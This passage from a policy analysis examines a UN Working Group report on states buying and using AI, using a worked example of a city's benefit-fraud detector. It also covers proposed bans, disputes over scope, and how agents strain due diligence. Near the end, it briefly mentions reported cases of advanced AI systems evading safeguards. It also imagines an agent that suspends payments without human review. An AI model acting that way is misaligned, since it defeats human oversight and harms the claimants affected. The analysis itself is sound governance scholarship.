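| Pillar | Paragraphs | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| State duty | 11–35 | 25 | General trends (9), introduction to the states' roles (2), states as regulators (6), as buyers (4), as users (4) |
| Business responsibility | 36–55 | 20 | General problems (5), policy commitments (1), due diligence step by step (7), uses in the workplace, decision-making and marketing (7) |
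| Remedy | 56–60 | 5 | Obstacles, court cases, complaints procedures |

The report has only four paragraphs on states as buyers, which is surprisingly few for one about procurement. They cover dependence on vendors, secrecy, standard contract terms and officials' lack of expertise.

The duty to protect is also an awkward heading for some of the material, because when a welfare office uses a faulty AI system, the state itself does the harm. The experts address this by asking states to protect human rights as regulators and to respect them as buyers and users. This is legally sound, since states have both duties, but it means the same part of the report covers both a parliament writing labour law and a police force buying cameras.

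The report contains 34 recommendations: 15 to states, 12 to businesses, three to civil society and academia, three to international organisations and one to investors. None is addressed specifically to trade unions or national human rights institutions, although the plan had listed both among the groups whose roles the report would clarify. Remedy gets more attention in the recommendations than in the analysis. Three of the 15 recommendations to states are about it, and the experts also ask companies to set up or join complaints procedures.

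Some of the recommendations are much more usable than others. A parliament could vote on shifting the burden of proof to businesses and public authorities, but establishing whether a company had ensured "transparency and accountability in all AI-related processes" would be much harder. The report does not rank its recommendations, but Sanchez-Graells (2025), in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, notes that an accompanying summary highlights five for states: stronger legal frameworks, compulsory due diligence, bans on harmful systems, access to remedy and international cooperation.

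### A city buys a fraud detector

Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 40,000 households and buys software that flags likely fraud. Staff suspend payments to flagged households while they investigate. The vendor says the software catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags only 5% of honest claimants.

If 1% of households are cheating, the software will flag 320 of the 400 fraudulent claims and 1,980 of the 39,600 honest ones. About 86% of the households that lose their payments will have done nothing wrong.

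The Working Group wants the city to find this out before it signs the contract. It criticizes states for mostly examining the effects of AI after the harm has occurred, as the Netherlands did with its benefit-fraud system. The Dutch government later set up a public register of algorithms and a procedure for assessing their effects on fundamental rights.

As a buyer, the city should carry out due diligence, consult the people the software might affect, and disclose the purchase. It should ask the vendor for documents on what the software can and cannot do and where its data came from. The experts point to Chile, which asks suppliers in its standard tender terms for statistical measures of fairness and an analysis of bias. They also point to model contract clauses that the European Union proposed in 2023. Khan (2025), in *Aligning AI Procurement with Human Rights*, also recommends a contractual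 right to audit, which would let the city run the software on its own past cases and check the vendor's error rates.

As a user of the software, the city should list it in a public register, tell claimants about it before switching it on, and have staff oversee its decisions. The experts want specific limits and safeguards for high-risk areas, including social protection. They also want independent oversight, which a city can hardly provide for itself. They address all their recommendations to "States" and do not say which ones a local authority could carry out alone.

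A claimant whose payment stops should be able to learn that software flagged her and get an explanation she can understand. She should be able to challenge the decision in court or through a complaints body. If the law shifted the burden of proof as the experts recommend, she would not have to prove that the software had harmed her. The experts do not specify what the city would have to prove instead. She cannot use the report itself to enforce any of this, so her position depends on existing national law. She also cannot switch to another provider, which is one reason the experts consider harm from public services particularly severe.

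The report largely excludes the vendor's own conduct, including how it designed the model, what it paid the people who labelled the data and whether it did its own due diligence. The boundary is loose, though, because a city that asks where the data came from is asking about development, and the experts mention the exploitation of workers in AI supply chains as a problem that buyers overlook. The city can refuse to buy if the answers are poor. A small city may not have much influence over a large vendor, but several cities could agree on the same conditions. The experts recommend this kind of cooperation to businesses.

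### From due diligence to red lines

Under due diligence, the organisation that wants a system decides whether to buy it. A company is supposed to consider how grave the harm would be, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could undo it. It may then decide not to buy, whereas a red line would forbid the purchase whatever the company concluded.

Early in its analysis, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights writes that some AI systems are "fundamentally incompatible with human rights" and that states need to discuss when not to develop or deploy AI. In its conclusions, it calls on the international community to agree urgently on a list of prohibited uses and proposes four: remote real-time facial recognition, mass surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring (rating people on their behaviour and treating them accordingly). It also recommends that each state prohibit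 any AI system that cannot comply with human rights standards.

The report gives little argument for the four bans. Predictive policing and social scoring first appear in the conclusions. The argument for banning real-time facial recognition is presumably that the system has to scan everyone in a crowd to find one person, and better accuracy would not change that. But better accuracy might answer some objections to predictive policing. If the objection is biased data, a police force might claim to have corrected it, and the experts would need to explain why that isn't enough.

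They also overstate the gap in existing law, writing that current legislation "does not set absolute limits" three paragraphs after noting that the EU's AI Act bans certain systems. Their real concern seems to be that an organisation can complete the Act's impact assessment without reaching any defined point at which it must stop.

The city's fraud detector is not on the list, so it would go through due diligence. If it scored households on their shopping or their friends, it might count as social scoring, but the experts give no definition that would settle this. The city would also have to stop if the software could not meet human rights standards, but this recommendation has the same weakness as due diligence unless an independent body assesses whether the software meets them.

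According to GCHRAGD, Switzerland called the passage on red lines bold and much needed in the Council, and Pakistan agreed that the lack of red lines multiplies the risks. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was still calling for agreed limits on advanced AI (Katanich, 2026, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*).

### Objections to the scope

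The report does not cover AI development, so it leaves out the companies with the most power over AI. Bolivia's delegation told the Council that large technology corporations accumulate data and resources and control how AI develops. Jakulevičienė replied that development and use are "very much connected", but the report dealt only with procurement and deployment. She pointed out that a country with no AI industry can still write human rights requirements into its tenders.

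The exclusion is defensible because OHCHR's report to the same session covers companies that develop AI. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, that report includes data collection and the often exploitative conditions of workers who prepare the data. A buyer still needs both reports, because much of what can go wrong with a fraud detector is determined before the city buys it.

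The report's omission of armed conflict, which it does not explain, is harder to justify. Iran and the State of Palestine both accused Israel of using AI to target civilians and urged the Working Group to address it. According to GCHRAGD, Jakulevičienė acknowledged the subject's importance but said the report's limited scope had ruled it out. But nothing in the stated scope excludes it, since a defence ministry that buys a targeting system from a contractor is a state procuring AI that it did not develop. The experts also criticise the Council of Europe's convention for exempting national security and defence, and they recommend special safeguards in "conflict-affected areas".

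The report relies on states to regulate companies and places no direct obligations on transnational corporations. The Sikh Human Rights Group objected to this, but the Working Group has no power to create such obligations. It can only ask states to make due diligence compulsory, which would bind companies through national law.

That answer works only where a legislature acts. Juventum, another organisation in the same debate, pointed out that a corporation can still base its AI operations in a country with weak rules. States including Chile, Cuba and Malawi used the session to support a binding treaty on business and human rights. The Institute for NGO Research took nearly the opposite view, praising the experts for treating the Guiding Principles as a positive instrument rather than a means of punishing companies.

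Sanchez-Graells broadly agrees with the report but draws stronger conclusions from it. Sanchez-Graells argues that regulating AI through procurement cannot work if officials lack the skills to question a vendor, because the approach depends on those skills. The existing rules also tend to exempt the most dangerous uses, such as defence and intelligence. Sanchez-Graells therefore favours a dedicated authority to oversee AI in the public sector and wants governments to slow down adoption until they have the means to govern it. Otherwise they accumulate systems that nobody has checked properly, and these become part of how public services run.

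The experts' recommendations on training and independent oversight partly address this criticism, but none of the 34 is for states to slow adoption in general. Sanchez-Graells's argument seems stronger, because training a procurement department takes years and the experts themselves describe adoption as rapid. Slowing down would also delay useful systems, however, which the blog post does not take into account. The post's agreement with the experts' diagnosis is not independent confirmation, because the experts cite Sanchez-Graells's book three times.

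### General-purpose models and agents

A general-purpose model can write letters, summarise files, answer questions and produce software, and the buyer often decides how to use it only after the purchase. An AI agent carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. Both are now common purchases and cause problems for a scheme designed around narrow AI.

Suppose that instead of buying a fraud detector, the city gives its welfare staff a general assistant to help with letters. A caseworker pastes in a claimant's file and asks whether anything looks suspicious. The caseworker is now using the assistant to detect fraud, a use the city never assessed, registered or announced. The experts recommend repeating due diligence throughout a system's life, which might eventually catch the new use. But they assume that the buyer can compare a system's intended purpose with its effects,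 and the city never intended the assistant to detect fraud.

An agent could do more damage. If the city told one to reduce overpayments, it might request bank records, write to employers and suspend payments before anyone had looked at the case. A person overseeing each decision would have to supervise every step, which would remove much of the reason for buying an agent.

The experts chose to focus on narrow AI, although general-purpose models were already in wide use when they finished the report in May 2025. This focus kept the subject manageable and suited the best-documented cases of harm, such as welfare systems and hiring software, but it also made the report date quickly.

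OHCHR addressed some of the gap in a report on states' duties, published on 18 June 2026. García Salamanca, in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, describes four features of AI that it identifies as obstacles to due diligence:

- **Opacity.** Officials may be unable to explain a system's output, and agents that interact with each other make this worse.
- **Scale.** A small error rate can affect a whole population quickly.
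- **Dependence on data.** Systems need data whose collection invades privacy, and they sometimes rely on correlations that have no causal basis.
- **Scattered supply chains.** Developers, cloud providers and data labellers may work in different countries, so that no state oversees the whole system.

OHCHR concludes that due diligence must identify indirect and cumulative effects from multiple AI agents, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. OHCHR also covers two subjects that the Working Group had left out: the design and development of AI, and its military uses. States' duties extend to both, according to the CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*.

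The Working Group and OHCHR differ most on uncertainty. The Working Group says states should prohibit systems that cannot comply with human rights standards. OHCHR applies the precautionary principle, under which a state may have to refrain from using AI in a high-risk area if it cannot adequately assess or reduce the danger. García Salamanca reads this as effectively requiring the state to show that a system is safe. Welfare administration is one of the high-risk areas, so a city that could not assess how its AI agent might affect claimants would have to refrain from using it.

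In September 2026, Türk addressed an open letter to states and to companies building the most advanced models, according to Europa Press' *La ONU insta a Estados y empresas a gobernar la IA* (2026). He warned that agents can intensify existing harms because they act with little or no human supervision, and he referred to recent cases of advanced systems evading safeguards. He also supported limits on AI systems that redesign themselves to become more capable. A buyer could not impose such limits through a procurement contract for a finished product.

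On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council adopted its first detailed resolution devoted solely to AI and human rights. It covers design and development as well as use, and its preamble cites the Guiding Principles, as Yuval Shany explains in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*. The resolution calls for due diligence by states and businesses.

Neither the Working Group nor OHCHR offers a good way to deal with governments that are unwilling or unable to do these assessments. García Salamanca points out that OHCHR ends by inviting states to use its advisory services and proposes no binding way to check compliance. Advice might help a city that lacks expertise, but it would do little to deter a government that wants the system regardless of the risks.
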